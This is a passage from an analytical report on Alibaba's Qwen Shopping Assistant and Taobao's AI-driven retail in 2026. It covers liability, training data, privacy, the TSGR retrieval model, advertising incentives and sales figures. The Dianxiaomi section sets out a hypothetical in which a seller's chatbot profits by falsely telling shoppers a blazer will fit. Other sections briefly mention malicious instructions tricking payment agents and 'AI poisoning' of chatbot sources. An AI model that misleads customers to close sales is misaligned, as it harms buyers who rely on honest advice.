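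Lu Lei, a deputy governor of China's central bank, told a payments forum in August that existing rules and dispute procedures are based on a human making the final decision and don't fit transactions that an agent starts. 吴 (2026), in *财经深一度｜当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线*, also reports that Han Xinyi, the chairman of Alipay's payment company, listed the limits of responsibility among the questions the industry still had to resolve.

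Ant International, which runs Ant Group's business abroad, has a new type of business account that an AI agent can hold. The company promises to cover all losses if a malicious instruction tricks the agent or if the agent misreads an instruction, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*. That promise doesn't extend to Taobao shoppers, and Alibaba's launch announcement contains nothing similar.

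For now, the shopper's best protection is an older rule in Chinese consumer law that lets people return most goods bought online within seven days without giving a reason, though they usually pay the postage. If a blazer is the wrong size, the shopper faces only the postage and some inconvenience. The rule excludes fresh food and made-to-order goods.

In November, Alibaba, Ant Group and 18 other organisations also signed a broader pledge on AI agents. They promised that users will keep final control over important matters, as reported in Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). An automatic order at a price the shopper set three weeks earlier could break that promise, depending on whether a 595-yuan blazer is an important matter and whether advance consent counts as final control.

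### The first trials by journalists

Global Times and China Daily tried the Qwen app around the launch. Global Times entered product keywords and got recommendations over several rounds of conversation. China Daily, in Cheng's report, found that the app could follow a longer conversation and adjust its suggestions as the user's preferences changed.

Both papers tested the Qwen app instead of the assistant in Taobao. Neither reported a failure, but neither described buying anything. Both are run by the Chinese state, which promotes the use of AI agents. The trials are evidence that the app could hold a conversation about products, but they don't show whether its suggestions were good, its discounts were correct or the right goods arrived.

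Even a well-run trial would need many purchases. In the picture-based test by Hao and colleagues, the best model's first suggestion was unsuitable about 35% of the time. If the Qwen app did no better, two journalists who each tried it once would have a 42% chance (0.65²) of both getting a good first suggestion, and might then reasonably conclude that it works.

Jacob Cooke, who runs the marketing firm WPIC, was more enthusiastic in comments to Inside Retail. He has tried AI shopping on several platforms, in China and elsewhere, and considers Qwen by far the most effective model for it, but he gave no examples or numbers.

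In a better test, testers would give the assistant perhaps 100 requests written in advance, and someone who doesn't know its answers would search Taobao by hand for the same things. The testers would then order the goods, count the errors in size and colour, compare the prices, and try to return a few items through the chat. This would cost tens of thousands of yuan, which a consumer association could afford.

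### "Trained on the full catalogue"

Cooke says Qwen leads because Alibaba trained it on the company's transaction data and now on the entire product catalogue. Alibaba words this slightly differently, saying that it "refined" the Qwen model on more than two decades of transaction data and merchant operations, and that the Taobao assistant is "trained on" the full catalogue and billions of customer reviews. These phrases could mean several quite different things.

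The most literal meaning is that Alibaba trained the model on the text of every listing. That is possible. The Relevance Verifier in LEAPS processes about 1,500 tokens per product, so 4 billion products would come to 6 trillion tokens, which is within the range companies use to train large models. But models recall individual facts from training unreliably, and the assistant would still need to search the live catalogue for current prices and stock, so memorising the listings would add little.

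More likely, Alibaba trained the model on a selection of listings and reviews, so that it learned how sellers write and what buyers complain about, and lets it look up the rest. The LEAPS engineers did this on a small scale with their Query Expander.

Developers could also use transaction data to train the model. They can turn past purchases into training examples, each pairing a request with the product the person then bought, or use purchases as the score in reinforcement learning. Both methods have a similar weakness, because people buy things they regret. A model trained to predict purchases will learn to recommend a cheap blazer with a flattering photo, unless the developers also count returns.

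Most of the useful data probably comes from the last few years. An order from 2006 is almost no help in choosing a phone or blazer in 2026, though older records may help with patterns that change slowly, such as what people buy in the months after a baby arrives.

Another possibility is that the language model itself learned little from transactions. Taobao's search and ranking models already learn from clicks and purchases, and an assistant that calls them benefits from that training. "Refined on transaction data" would then accurately describe the whole service but not the Qwen model.

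Alibaba didn't say in its announcement which of these it did. Nor did it specify the version of Qwen, the amount of data or the training method, or compare the refined model with an ordinary one. The claim that this training gives Alibaba an advantage over companies without such data is reasonable, but the launch material includes no measurements to support it.

### Order history, photos and conversations

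Using purchase records for training affects privacy differently from using them for personal advice. In training, one person's orders are mixed with those of hundreds of millions of others. The model usually retains general patterns, though language models sometimes memorise individual details too. Removing one person's data afterwards is difficult because it isn't stored in any one place in the model.

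To give personal advice, the app looks up the shopper's orders while it composes an answer. Yu and Hall reported before the launch that it would also use shopping preferences. Alibaba can delete these records or exclude them from the chat without retraining a model. Mistakes are also easier to see, such as recommending nappies to someone who once bought a present for a friend's baby.

The planned reminders would use the same records. If someone has ordered washing powder every 42 days on average, the app might send a message on day 38. That would be convenient for washing powder, but reminders about medicines or pregnancy tests would be less welcome, particularly on an account shared by a family, where relatives could see them.

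People's messages in the Qwen app may reveal more about them than their purchases do. Alibaba says the app helps shoppers discover "latent needs during their daily conversations", which can be about anything because people use it as a general chatbot. A person who asks about back pain could see a suggestion for a mattress, and someone who describes a divorce could see one for furniture. People know that a shopping site wants to sell them something, but they may not have this in mind when they ask a chatbot for advice about their health or marriage.

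Virtual try-on adds photographs of people's bodies to the data Alibaba holds, and the price tracker adds the exact price each person is willing to pay. If 1,000 people have set a target of 600 yuan for a blazer, a seller who knows this has little reason to lower the price to 550. The launch announcement doesn't address whether sellers can see the targets, how long Alibaba keeps the photos, or whether users can stop the app from using their orders and conversations to make recommendations.

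## From July 2026: which sellers' products reach the shopper

When an assistant shows three blazers, the sellers of all the others get nothing from that conversation. An assistant can only recommend products that its searches return. In July 2026, Zhan and colleagues at Taobao and Zhejiang University described TSGR (Taobao Search Generative Retrieval), a new retrieval model for Taobao's general search engine. They don't mention the Qwen Shopping Assistant. If the assistant sends its queries to the ordinary engine, as LEAPS does, TSGR affects which products it can recommend, but no published source documents that it does so.

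### A three-part identifier

Word matching looks up products in an index, and embedding search compares lists of numbers. TSGR instead has a language model write the identifiers of suitable products, as it would write the next words of a sentence. This works only if similar products have similar identifiers, because random serial numbers have no pattern for the model to learn.

Each identifier therefore has three parts:

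- The category number places the product in one of Taobao's 8,100 or so categories, such as dining tables, and in one of four subdivisions.
- The cluster number identifies a group of closely similar products. To calculate it, the researchers average the embeddings of the products in the group and subtract the average for the category, which leaves whatever distinguishes these tables from dining tables in general.
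- The place number is the product's position within its cluster, with the most-clicked product of the past 30 days in first place.

A product can have up to four place numbers, because shoppers who want different things click on different products. For each cluster, the researchers pick up to three search words and make a separate ranking for each, based only on clicks that followed searches with that word. They skip words that led to clicks on more than 80% of the cluster's products, because a term like "dining table" wouldn't help tell dining tables apart.

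One of the paper's own examples is a cluster of dining tables with the numbers 10278 and 7631, where "solid wood" is one of the chosen words. Suppose it contained only these three tables, with invented click counts:

| Table | All clicks | Clicks after "solid wood" searches | Usual place | Place for "solid wood" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marble top | 900 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Oak | 300 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
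| Pine | 50 | 40 | 3 | 2 |

The oak table's identifier is 10278-7631-1 in a search for a solid wood dining table and 10278-7631-2 in a search that matches none of the cluster's words. If a search matches several of those words, TSGR uses the ranking for the word most strongly tied to the cluster.

Low place numbers give a product an advantage. Every cluster has a product in place 1 but few have one in place 5,000, so the model is trained on low numbers far more often and becomes more likely to produce them. The researchers put popular products in the low places, which makes the model favour those products.

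### From a search to 1,500 candidates

The model that writes the identifiers is a small version of Qwen with half a billion parameters. Its input is the search, the shopper's gender, age and level of spending power, and a list of products the shopper has looked at or bought. It calculates how likely each category number is, then each cluster number given the category, then each place number given both. The probability of a complete identifier is the product of the three:

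*P(identifier) = P(category) × P(cluster | category) × P(place | category, cluster)*

The three parts allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, too many to check one by one. TSGR uses beam search, which keeps only the most likely candidates at each step. It keeps 400 category numbers, then 400 pairs of category and cluster, then 10,000 complete identifiers. For the first two parts, it also rules out combinations that don't belong to any product.

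A smaller version, with invented probabilities, keeps two category numbers, two pairs and three complete identifiers. For "solid wood dining table", the model gives dining tables a probability of 0.60 and desks 0.30, and both stay in. The next step looks like this:

| Cluster | Category × cluster | Probability | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectangular dining tables | 0.60 × 0.50 | 0.30 | yes |
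| Wooden desks | 0.30 × 0.90 | 0.27 | yes |
| Folding dining tables | 0.60 × 0.40 | 0.24 | no |

Within the rectangular tables, the model gives oak a probability of 0.70, pine 0.20 and marble 0.10. Multiplying by the cluster's 0.30 gives oak 0.21 and pine 0.06. The most likely desk has a place probability of 0.50, which gives it 0.135 (0.27 × 0.50). The search therefore keeps the oak table, the desk and the pine table, in that order. The best folding table might have scored higher than all three, at 0.216 (0.24 × 0.90), but the search had already dropped its cluster. Keeping 400 clusters makes such losses rarer but doesn't rule them out.

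The real figures of 10,000 identifiers from 400 clusters work out to an average of 25 products per cluster. A table placed 300th in its cluster is therefore unlikely to be among them, however well it suits the shopper.

A second component, the value-aware ranking module, then reorders the candidates. It looks up facts that don't fit in an identifier, such as recent page views and payments, statistics about the seller, and how often the product and the search words have occurred together. It uses these to predict how likely the engine is to display the product and how likely the shopper is to click on it, then multiplies the two probabilities. The desk might score 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, the oak table 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 and the pine table 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.04, so the desk drops to last place. The module can also predict purchases, but including that prediction in the score made no real difference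 in the tests.

### What the training rewards

Before the model handles searches, it practises simpler tasks, such as giving the identifier for a product title or naming a product that people often buy along with another. The researchers then train it on more than 200 million interactions from two weeks of Taobao searches. They weight the model's errors by what the shopper did:

*loss = 3 × error on products bought + 2 × error on products clicked + 1 × error on products only shown + ranking error*

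The system accounts for relevance mainly through the shopper's behaviour, since people rarely click on a desk when they want a dining table. It accounts for commercial quality through the extra weight for purchases, the order of the place numbers and the ranking module.

This training favours products that already do well. Even a product the shopper saw and ignored counts as a weak success, so the model partly learns to repeat what the old engine displayed. A new pine table has no clicks and starts at the back of its cluster. TSGR gives it little help, though it can still reach shoppers through Taobao's other retrieval methods.

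TSGR sends its best 1,500 candidates straight to the ranking stage, skipping pre-ranking because Zhan and colleagues' ranking module already does that job. The researchers argue that the module does it better than a separate model, which learns from the mixed results of every retrieval method rather than from the kind of candidates TSGR produces. The module also reuses calculations TSGR made while processing the search, which helps keep the whole process within its 65-millisecond limit.

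### More orders, and slightly larger ones

The researchers tested the model offline on searches from the day after the training period, checking whether its candidates included the products people had engaged with. The table shows the hit rate, in percent, as they added each part. FORGE is an earlier Taobao method in which the last part of the identifier is random.

| Version | First 20 candidates | First 1,000 candidates |
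| --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE | 43.3 | 77.4 |
| New identifiers | 46.4 | 81.8 |
| With the practice tasks | 46.9 | 82.2 |
| With a separate pre-ranking model | 42.5 | 85.5 |
| With the ranking module instead | 45.9 | 86.5 |

The ranking module slightly lowers the hit rate for the first 20 candidates but raises it by more than four points for the first 1,000. This suits retrieval, because a later stage decides the final order. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with predicted clicks and purchases as the reward, but left it out because it added only about half a point.

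In a 38-day A/B test on 1% of Taobao's search traffic, TSGR increased product page views by 0.43%, transactions by 1.12% and the value of goods sold by 1.64%. Taobao has since deployed it fully. The paper describes the tested version both as an addition to the existing retrieval methods and as a replacement for them, so it's hard to know exactly what produced the gains.

Sales value rose faster than the number of transactions, so the average transaction became about 0.5% larger. Shoppers may have found better products that cost a little more, put more in their baskets, or seen fewer cheap products. Any of these could produce the same figures, and the test didn't measure returns or satisfaction.

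### Product data that an assistant can check

A person can make up for a poor listing by looking at it closely. Liu Xingliang, a technology analyst, gave Reuters the example of a shopper who asks a chatbot for a washing machine that fits a narrow balcony, runs quietly at night and stays within a budget. Someone browsing a results page might open a listing and see from a photo with a tape measure across the front that the machine is 50 centimetres wide. An assistant that compares hundreds of listings and shows three is more likely to pick a machine whose seller entered the width as a number.

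The same applies to every condition. In the earlier example with five properties, only 8% of the suitable products matched on all five because sellers stated each one 60% of the time. If sellers stated each one 90% of the time, 59% would match (0.9⁵). Reading the text in pictures and customer reviews, as LEAPS does, recovers some of the missing information, but it's a poor substitute for a field labelled "width". To place an order, the agent also needs the exact size, colour, price and stock level as data.

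Wang Qiang, a vice president of Alibaba's wholesale site 1688, expects this to matter more as buyers and sellers both start to use agents. In 新华网's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (2026), Wang says that sellers will have to make their products readable by AI, with standard specifications, traceable quality, reliable delivery and guaranteed after-sales service. Traceability matters because a dishonest seller will list a 70-decibel washing machine as 62 decibels if that gets it into the answer, and a shopper can't hear the difference until the machine arrives.

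Large brands can pay people to fill in all these fields, while a family business with 400 listings may not have the time. Alibaba offers software for this. In October it launched QwenWork E-commerce, an AI product that connects to a seller's Taobao and Tmall data and handles store operations, sales analysis, advertising and customer service. Taobao and Tmall also presented an "AI business manager" in September that writes promotional material and puts products on sale. Alibaba says the business manager makes merchants 80% more efficient, but doesn't explain how it measured that.

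### Paying for a place in the answer

Some brands instead hire advisers in generative engine optimisation (GEO), named after search engine optimisation, the older business of getting websites to the top of search results. In *Brands Compete for Visibility in AI Chatbots*, Liu (2025) reported during that year's Double 11 that brands in finance, education, consumer goods and home appliances were setting aside money to try GEO. China Internet Watch's *Qwen and Doubao closed China’s AI shopping loop* (2026) reports that the Chinese GEO market grew 215% in the year to the second quarter of 2025.

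An adviser typically asks several chatbots the questions a customer might ask, such as "which washing machine is quiet?", and records which brands come up and which web pages the answers rely on. The adviser then rewrites the brand's own pages to answer those questions directly, and tries to get the brand mentioned in the articles and reviews that the chatbots use. These practices range from ordinary good writing to something closer to planting false evidence. In March 2026, a group of 16 Chinese organisations signed a pledge against "AI poisoning".

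It's also unclear how much brands get for their money. GEO firms told Liu that their service mainly brings exposure, because purchases that begin with an AI answer are hard to track. Advice designed for chatbots that read the open web may not help much inside Taobao, because the Qwen Shopping Assistant draws on Taobao's catalogue and reviews. Sellers would do better to improve their listings than to place articles elsewhere. Fake reviews could still influence an assistant that summarises 5,000 reviews, just as they influence people.

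### A brand that the assistant leaves out

A brand can lose sales even if its products and prices stay the same. Ben Cavender, who runs the Shanghai consultancy China Market Research Group, told Reuters that shoppers' use of AI assistants can hurt brands that stop appearing in product searches as a result (The Straits Times, *China’s Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*). He added that some brands benefit more than others from how platforms tune their systems or from the brands' own pricing.

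Suppose 1,000 people buy a washing machine in a week, and 6% of them choose a brand that usually appears fifth on the results page, so it sells 60 machines. If 300 of the 1,000 instead ask an assistant that always recommends the same three other brands, and buy one of those, the brand sells only 42 machines to the remaining 700, a loss of 30%. Bidding more for keywords won't bring the 300 back, because they never open the results page.

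The brand does better if the assistant adapts its answers to each request. If it makes an unusually narrow machine that is the best choice for 30 of those 300 people, and half of those 30 buy it, it sells 15 machines through the chat and recovers most of the loss. Taobao and Tmall's management makes roughly this argument, according to *AI导购，要让消费者看得明明白白* (郭, 2026). They say that AI doesn't naturally prefer large brands and that any product relevant to a request has a chance to be matched, which could help small brands and niche goods. 郭, a reporter for the Securities Times, warns that small sellers who can't keep up with the new methods may still disappear from the answers.

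Both could be true, depending on the request. An assistant has little reason to look beyond the best sellers for "a good washing machine", but it does for one that is "50 centimetres wide and quiet at night". TSGR's usual ranking similarly favours the most popular products, while its word-specific rankings favour those that suit the search.

The form of the answer also affects which products shoppers see. China Internet Watch found that the Qwen app returns a list of products, whereas ByteDance's Doubao is more likely to lead the shopper to a single one. A brand in second place still has a chance on Qwen's list. 黎 (2026), *用AI购物，真香还是大可不必？*, describes a shopper who asked an unnamed platform's assistant about gym equipment. The first suggestion was neither the cheapest nor the best-known brand, but the shopper could press a button to see more products at other prices.

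### Dianxiaomi, the seller's chatbot

AI now also answers most of the questions that shoppers ask sellers. Dianxiaomi, the chatbot that sellers use in their shops, previously relied on scripted replies. When Alibaba launched the shopping assistant in May, it said it was using trillions of tokens to replace those scripts with agents that can hold complex conversations and close sales.

By September, Dianxiaomi could find a product from a picture and process returns and exchanges, and AI was handling more than 60% of customer enquiries on the platform directly. 程 (2026), in *淘天服贸会集中落地五项AI应用*, also reports that the share of enquiries leading to a purchase rose by 10%. If that is a relative increase, a seller who used to make 20 sales from 100 enquiries would now make 22. The report gives no starting figure. It also doesn't mention a control group, so part of the increase may have other causes,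 such as faster replies during a sale.

Dianxiaomi works for the seller, which can affect its advice. A shopper who asks whether a size M blazer will fit wants an honest answer, but the seller wants an order. The cost of returns only partly discourages false promises. If a sale earns the seller 100 yuan, a return costs 30, and 60% of doubtful buyers return the blazer, saying "yes, it will fit" earns an average of 22 yuan (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30), while saying "probably not" earns nothing unless the shopper remembers the good advice and comes back.

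Alibaba supplies the AI on both sides of such a conversation. The Qwen Shopping Assistant is supposed to help the shopper choose, and Dianxiaomi helps the seller sell. Nothing published shows whether the two exchange information. An exchange could help the shopper if the assistant got a washing machine's exact width from Dianxiaomi, but it could harm the shopper if Dianxiaomi received the most they would pay.

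### Whether sellers can pay for a recommendation

Alibaba's launch announcement doesn't mention advertising or commission. China Internet Watch later wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance had both "signaled" that they would keep paid placements out of AI recommendations at launch, but it didn't quote either company or name a source. Even if this is accurate, "at launch" leaves Alibaba free to add paid placements later.

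ByteDance has been a little more specific about Doubao, saying that in its local services business, such as restaurants, sellers can't pay to change the order of recommendations and only pay a service fee after a sale. 郭, who reports this reply, points out that a fee on sales can also distort advice, because it gives the platform a reason to push goods with high margins and commissions.

Commission could distort advice on Taobao more for some questions than for others. Tmall's rates vary mostly by type of product, so two similar washing machines at the same price bring in about the same commission. The difference is larger when the shopper hasn't chosen a type of product. If someone asks what to buy with a first pay cheque, the assistant could suggest a 500-yuan scarf or 800-yuan headphones. If the commission is 5% on scarves and 2% on headphones, Alibaba earns 25 yuan from the scarf and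 16 from the headphones.

Ranking products by expected commission can favor a more expensive one even when every seller pays the same rate. Suppose the rate is 2%. A washing machine for 1,600 yuan that 30% of shoppers would buy brings in an average of 9.60 yuan. One for 2,000 yuan that 25% would buy brings in 10 yuan, so it would rank first even though fewer shoppers would buy it. No seller would have paid for that position, so there would be no advertisement to label. There is no evidence that Alibaba ranks products this way, but a shopper who saw only the assistant's answer couldn't tell whether it did.

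Advertising might also have an indirect effect. The inputs that Zhan and colleagues list for TSGR include clicks but not bids or commission rates. If TSGR counts clicks on advertisements, a seller who advertises heavily for a month moves up in the cluster and becomes more likely to appear in unpaid results. An assistant that uses those results could then favour big advertisers even without a rule to do so.

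黎 quotes social media users who complain that AI shopping guides always recommend whoever spends the most on advertising and leave out cheap bestsellers with excellent ratings. These are impressions, and people may easily mistake an ordinary bad recommendation for a paid one. In a survey of 4,308 people by Shanghai's consumer council, 84.56% had tried choosing products with AI, but only 16.06% thought it could match products precisely. 黎's conclusion that over 80% find the recommendations unreliable goes too far, since a person can find advice useful without calling it precise.

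A seller could test the suspicion by doubling its advertising bids for a random half of its products, then asking the assistant the same 200 questions every day and counting how often it recommends products from each half. An immediate gain for the half with higher bids would suggest a direct effect, while a gain that built up over several weeks would look more like the indirect effect of extra clicks.

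### Advice that also sells

An assistant gives reasons for the few products it shows, and a language model can write convincing reasons for almost any decent washing machine. "Quiet enough for night use" may be true of both the recommended machine and a better one the assistant left out. The shopper would read the same sentence if the assistant had chosen the machine because its seller paid.

Under the Chinese rules on labelling paid results, a paid place in the chat should already need a label. According to 郭, enforcement guidance treats a platform as an advertising publisher if its algorithm adjusts the order of results, it adds shopping links, and the result amounts to an advertisement. It's much less clear what rule would apply to the more expensive washing machine that came first because of its commission. 郭 proposes that platforms should disclose whether a business relationship affected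 a recommendation, name the sources behind an answer, and explain how they order products. Disclosing business relationships would help most, provided it covered commission as well as advertising.

Alibaba's best reply is that good advice also increases sales. A shopper who gets a suitable washing machine keeps it and comes back to buy a dryer. Liu Bo, the president of Tmall, says that recommendations based on a person's situation lead to purchases far more often than broadly targeted advertising. Alibaba claimed in its November results that better recommendations create more chances to turn queries into sales. If better recommendations increase sales enough, Alibaba can earn more from commission without selling places in the answers.

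Liu's own example makes the argument less reassuring. A keen hiker asks a language model about sore knees. The model suggests that the hiker may lack certain nutrients and recommends a supplement, which the hiker buys. The sale succeeds, but the hiker might have been better off resting, buying different shoes or seeing a doctor. 新华网 reports that Liu describes the change as one from meeting demand to creating it. A high purchase rate is therefore weak evidence that a recommendation was good for the buyer.

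The reply also has to make up for the lost click fees, which in the air conditioner example meant more than doubling sales. That might be possible for detailed requests that used to return an empty page, but it seems unlikely for a search like "red dress".

Keeping advertisements out of the chat might also benefit shoppers less than it seems. In *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, Yu (2024) built an economic model of Amazon from data on searches, purchases and advertising bids. In the model, advertising can give shoppers useful information about products, but it can also worsen the results and raise prices. Removing it could help both consumers and sellers if Amazon kept its commission rate unchanged. If Amazon instead raised the rate to its most profitable level, both groups would be worse off than with the advertisements. Taobao's fees and sellers are different, but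 the same probably applies there, because sellers pass at least part of a higher commission on to shoppers. A promise to keep the chat free of advertisements would therefore help shoppers more if it came with a limit on commission.

### Seller fees in the September quarter

If the assistant were already reducing advertising revenue, the loss would eventually appear in customer management revenue. Inside Retail reported that this revenue was RMB 75.0 billion (US$11.2 billion) in the three months to 30 September 2026. It was 5% lower than a year earlier.

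Alibaba (2026) says that it would have risen by 1% on a like-for-like basis without the "contra revenue impact" of a new business development programme. Contra revenue is money that a company deducts from its sales instead of recording as a cost, usually because it goes back to customers. For example, if a seller pays Alibaba 100 yuan in fees and gets 6 yuan back as a reward for listing new products, Alibaba records 94 yuan of revenue. If Alibaba had spent the 6 yuan on posters instead, it would have recorded 100 yuan of revenue and 6 yuan of marketing costs, and made the same profit.

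The published percentages imply a deduction of around RMB 4.7 billion for the programme. Revenue fell 5% to RMB 75.0 billion, so it was about RMB 78.9 billion a year earlier, and 1% growth would have brought it to about RMB 79.7 billion.

The 1% figure is better for judging whether sellers are buying more advertising and making more sales. The 5% fall measures the change in what Alibaba kept after the deduction, which matters if it has to keep paying to retain its sellers.

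Neither figure can be attributed to the assistant. Customer management revenue covers every sale and advertisement on Taobao and Tmall, including the recommendation feed, and also depends on consumer spending, competition and fee changes. Growth had slowed to 1% in the December 2025 quarter, months before the launch.

These totals could easily hide an effect of the assistant. Suppose 2% of sales had moved to chats without advertisements, and Alibaba earned half as much on each. Customer management revenue would fall by 1%, or roughly RMB 0.8 billion, a sixth of the deduction for the programme. Extra sales through the chat could offset even that fall. To measure the effect, Alibaba would have to withhold the assistant from a random group of shoppers and compare what sellers paid to reach each group. It has the means to run such a test but has published no result.

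## By November 2026: how much the assistant was used and what it sold

The first 618 shopping festival with the Qwen Shopping Assistant began two days after the assistant's launch and ran from 13 May to 18 June, according to the dates used by the Beijing data firm Syntun. Syntun's *2026 "618" Promotion Report* (2026) repeats an industry description of the festival as "the first AI-native shopping festival". The report describes what the platforms did with AI but doesn't include a figure for how many people shopped with an assistant.

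In its results for the June quarter, Alibaba (2026) reported "rapid growth in user adoption" of the assistant since May, but didn't say how many people used it. Any new service that people use at all grows rapidly at first, because it starts from zero. If the assistant had gone from 10,000 users to a million, it would have grown a hundredfold and still have reached very few of Taobao's shoppers, who numbered more than 380 million a day in 2024.

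Sales at the 618 festival were weak. Syntun put them at 934 billion yuan across all online shopping, up 4% from the year before, when growth was 15.2%. Nearly all of the increase came from fast delivery. Sales on e-commerce platforms rose by only 0.9%, according to 經濟通's *《行業數據》內地618全網電商銷售總額9340億元，同比增4%* (2026).

The same article cites a Reuters calculation that average daily sales rose 9%, from 23.1 billion yuan to 25.2 billion. The calculation seems to compare different sets of sales, since the newer figure matches Syntun's total for all channels averaged over 37 days, while the older one matches sales on e-commerce platforms alone.

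The Next Web's *China’s 618 festival is all-in on AI. Its shoppers are not* (2026) cited an unnamed survey and reported that shoppers readily used AI to compare prices and find coupons, but were much less keen on letting it recommend a purchase or place an order. If that is right, a count of orders placed in the chat would miss much of the assistant's influence, since many people would ask it about products and then buy one outside the chat.

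### The Qwen app takes on more services

In June, Alibaba gave people more reasons to open the Qwen app by letting in outside companies, including Luckin Coffee, KFC and China Eastern Airlines (Caixin Global, *Alibaba Opens Qwen AI to Third-Party Services in Push for Agent Dominance*, 2026). According to Li's *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines* (2026), Alibaba also opened the app to agents made by others.

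In August, Alibaba launched an open platform where companies can build their own agents for the app. The first partners came from more than ten sectors. China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026) gives the example of the delivery company SF Express, whose agent remembers a user's address and can arrange a delivery from a one-sentence request.

In October, Alibaba added Qwen Go, an agent that carries out longer tasks, including shopping refunds. TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026) describes a trial in which the agent searched a user's flight history, found a delay that qualified for compensation and tried to phone customer support. The call failed, so it switched to a text chat and negotiated 70 yuan in cash. The user could watch each step on screen and stop it.

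Letting an agent handle refunds could make sales figures harder to interpret. People who know an agent will handle returns may order more freely and send more back. Orders would then rise faster than the value of the goods people keep.

### What the user figures count

On 20 August, Alibaba said that 250 million people had had their first AI-driven shopping experience through the Qwen app. The figure was 140 million at the end of February, after the Spring Festival giveaway, so the app added 110 million in a little under six months, a slower pace than during the giveaway.

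As in February, the count includes food, travel and other services, so the total becomes a poorer measure of activity on Taobao as the app adds more of them. The announcement also doesn't define an "experience", so it's unclear whether one requires an order.

The figure also can't show whether the May launch had its intended effect. Someone who ordered a free bubble tea in February and bought an air conditioner by chat in June is counted once, for the tea, so the June purchase doesn't change the total.

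The think tank of QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, put the app's average daily users at about 44 million in March and over 62 million in September, an increase of around 40%. It also found that about 27% of new users were still active after three days.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million by August (Alibaba) | people who have tried AI shopping in the Qwen app at least once, for goods or other services | what they bought and whether they did it again |
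| over 62 million a day in September (QbitAI) | people who used the Qwen app on an average day, for any purpose | whether they shopped |
| 27% after three days (QbitAI) | new users of the Qwen app who were still using it | whether they shopped, and how many stayed for months |
| "rapid growth" since May (Alibaba) | users of the Qwen Shopping Assistant in Taobao | the number of users |

The daily user figure is the best sign that use of the app didn't collapse after the free tea offer ended. But it doesn't show how many people used the app to shop, because it also includes people who only wanted other help, such as students working on essays.

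Three-day retention is a better measure for a chatbot than for a shop, because someone who buys an air conditioner on Monday doesn't need another by Thursday. A low figure therefore wouldn't prove that the advice was bad. It would be more useful to know what share of people who bought a Taobao product by chat in June did so again by September without a special coupon. None of the published figures includes repeat purchases.

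Estimates of monthly users also vary. Caixin Global put the Qwen app at 166 million in the first quarter and ByteDance's Doubao at 345 million. The Next Web reported around 300 million for Qwen "earlier in the year". The Next Web doesn't explain its figure, which may include people who use Qwen inside other Alibaba services.

### Double 11

Inside Retail described this year's Double 11 as the first in which a shopper could complete the whole purchase through an assistant. Sales grew 2.4% from 7 to 31 October, according to Syntun's early figures. Its final figures, up to 11 November, put growth at 4.8% and sales at 1.78 trillion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Singles Day sales rise 4.8pc to 1.78 trillion yuan*.

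Growth didn't double in eleven days, because the two figures cover different things. The first is for e-commerce platforms only, which sold 1,026.3 billion yuan of goods by the end of October, as 程 (2026), in *第十八个“双11*, reported. The second adds fast delivery and community group buying, where neighbours pool their orders. ABC Color's *Las ventas del Día del Soltero en China crecen un 4,8 %* (2026) breaks down the final total, which makes it possible to compare the two festivals:

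| | 618, billion yuan | Growth | Double 11, billion yuan | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-commerce platforms | 863.6 | 0.9% | 1,680 | 3.7% |
| Fast delivery | 62.8 | 112.3% | 89.1 | 33% |
| Community group buying | 7.6 | −39.6% | 8.3 | −7.4% |
| All | 934 | 4% | 1,780 | 4.8% |

The figure comparable to the early 2.4% is therefore 3.7%. Together they imply that sales on the platforms grew by nearly 6% in the first eleven days of November. 聯合新聞網's *「雙11」電商平台異常冷清 前4年沒公布最終GMV…陸媒揪原因* (2026), published on 11 November, cites an analysis that wrongly called growth slower than at 618. Growth on e-commerce platforms was faster than at 618 even in October.

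These growth figures don't show whether the Qwen Shopping Assistant increased sales. Official statistics in IT之家's *商务部：重点监测平台 1-10 月即时零售交易额增速超过两位数* (2026) show online sales of goods up 2.9% from January to October. Double 11 sales grew by 4.8%, so the platforms did slightly better during the festival than the market did over the year. But Double 11 sales had grown by 14.2% in 2025, before anyone could buy through the assistant. Crediting the assistant with the first difference would also mean blaming it for the second, a fall of two thirds in the growth rate, which is implausible.

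The assistant's effect on sales is hard to isolate because too much else changed. Consumers were cautious after a long fall in property prices. The government subsidised trade-ins in ten categories at 15%. Tmall also promoted instant discounts on individual items instead of vouchers such as 50 yuan off every 300, continuing a shift that began in 2025. Jacob Cooke of the marketing firm WPIC told Inside Retail that shoppers used to add items to their baskets to reach the voucher threshold and then return them. Without the vouchers, total orders could fall even if people kept just as much. Simpler discounts also leave less for an assistant to work out.

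Syntun estimates its figures from public information and its own models. The figures also cover rivals, and 經濟通's list of e-commerce platforms for 618 includes Tmall but not Taobao.

### JD.com's Dongdong and Douyin's chatbot

Alibaba's rivals released more usage figures. JD.com said nearly 80 million users asked its shopping assistant, Dongdong, for advice for this year's festival, more than three times as many as in 2025, The Straits Times reported. This suggests that asking an AI for shopping advice has become quite ordinary in China. The figure doesn't show how many of those users bought what Dongdong suggested, or how many asked one question and never returned.

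JD.com's end-of-festival report doesn't say how many people used Dongdong, judging by the account in 聯合新聞網's *京東「雙11」成果揭曉* (2026). It includes other AI figures, such as a peak in daily users of the company's JoyAI app at more than five times the usual level. Without the usual level, we can't tell how many people that was.

The only published figure for purchases covers Douyin, ByteDance's video and shopping app. WPIC estimated that about 5% of purchases there in October came through chatbot links. For products people tend to think about before buying, such as supplements, the share was above 20%.

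The 5% figure warrants caution. WPIC helps brands appear in AI-generated results, so it benefits if they believe these results matter. It's unclear from the published account whether the data covers all of Douyin or a sample of sellers. Inside Retail reported that Douyin was handing out coupons through Doubao, so some people may have used the chatbot to get a discount on something they had already chosen.

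The figure may not carry over to Taobao either. People often open Douyin to watch videos, and a chatbot gives them a new way to look for a particular product. Taobao's users come to shop, and most already know its search box well.

### What Alibaba published and what it withheld

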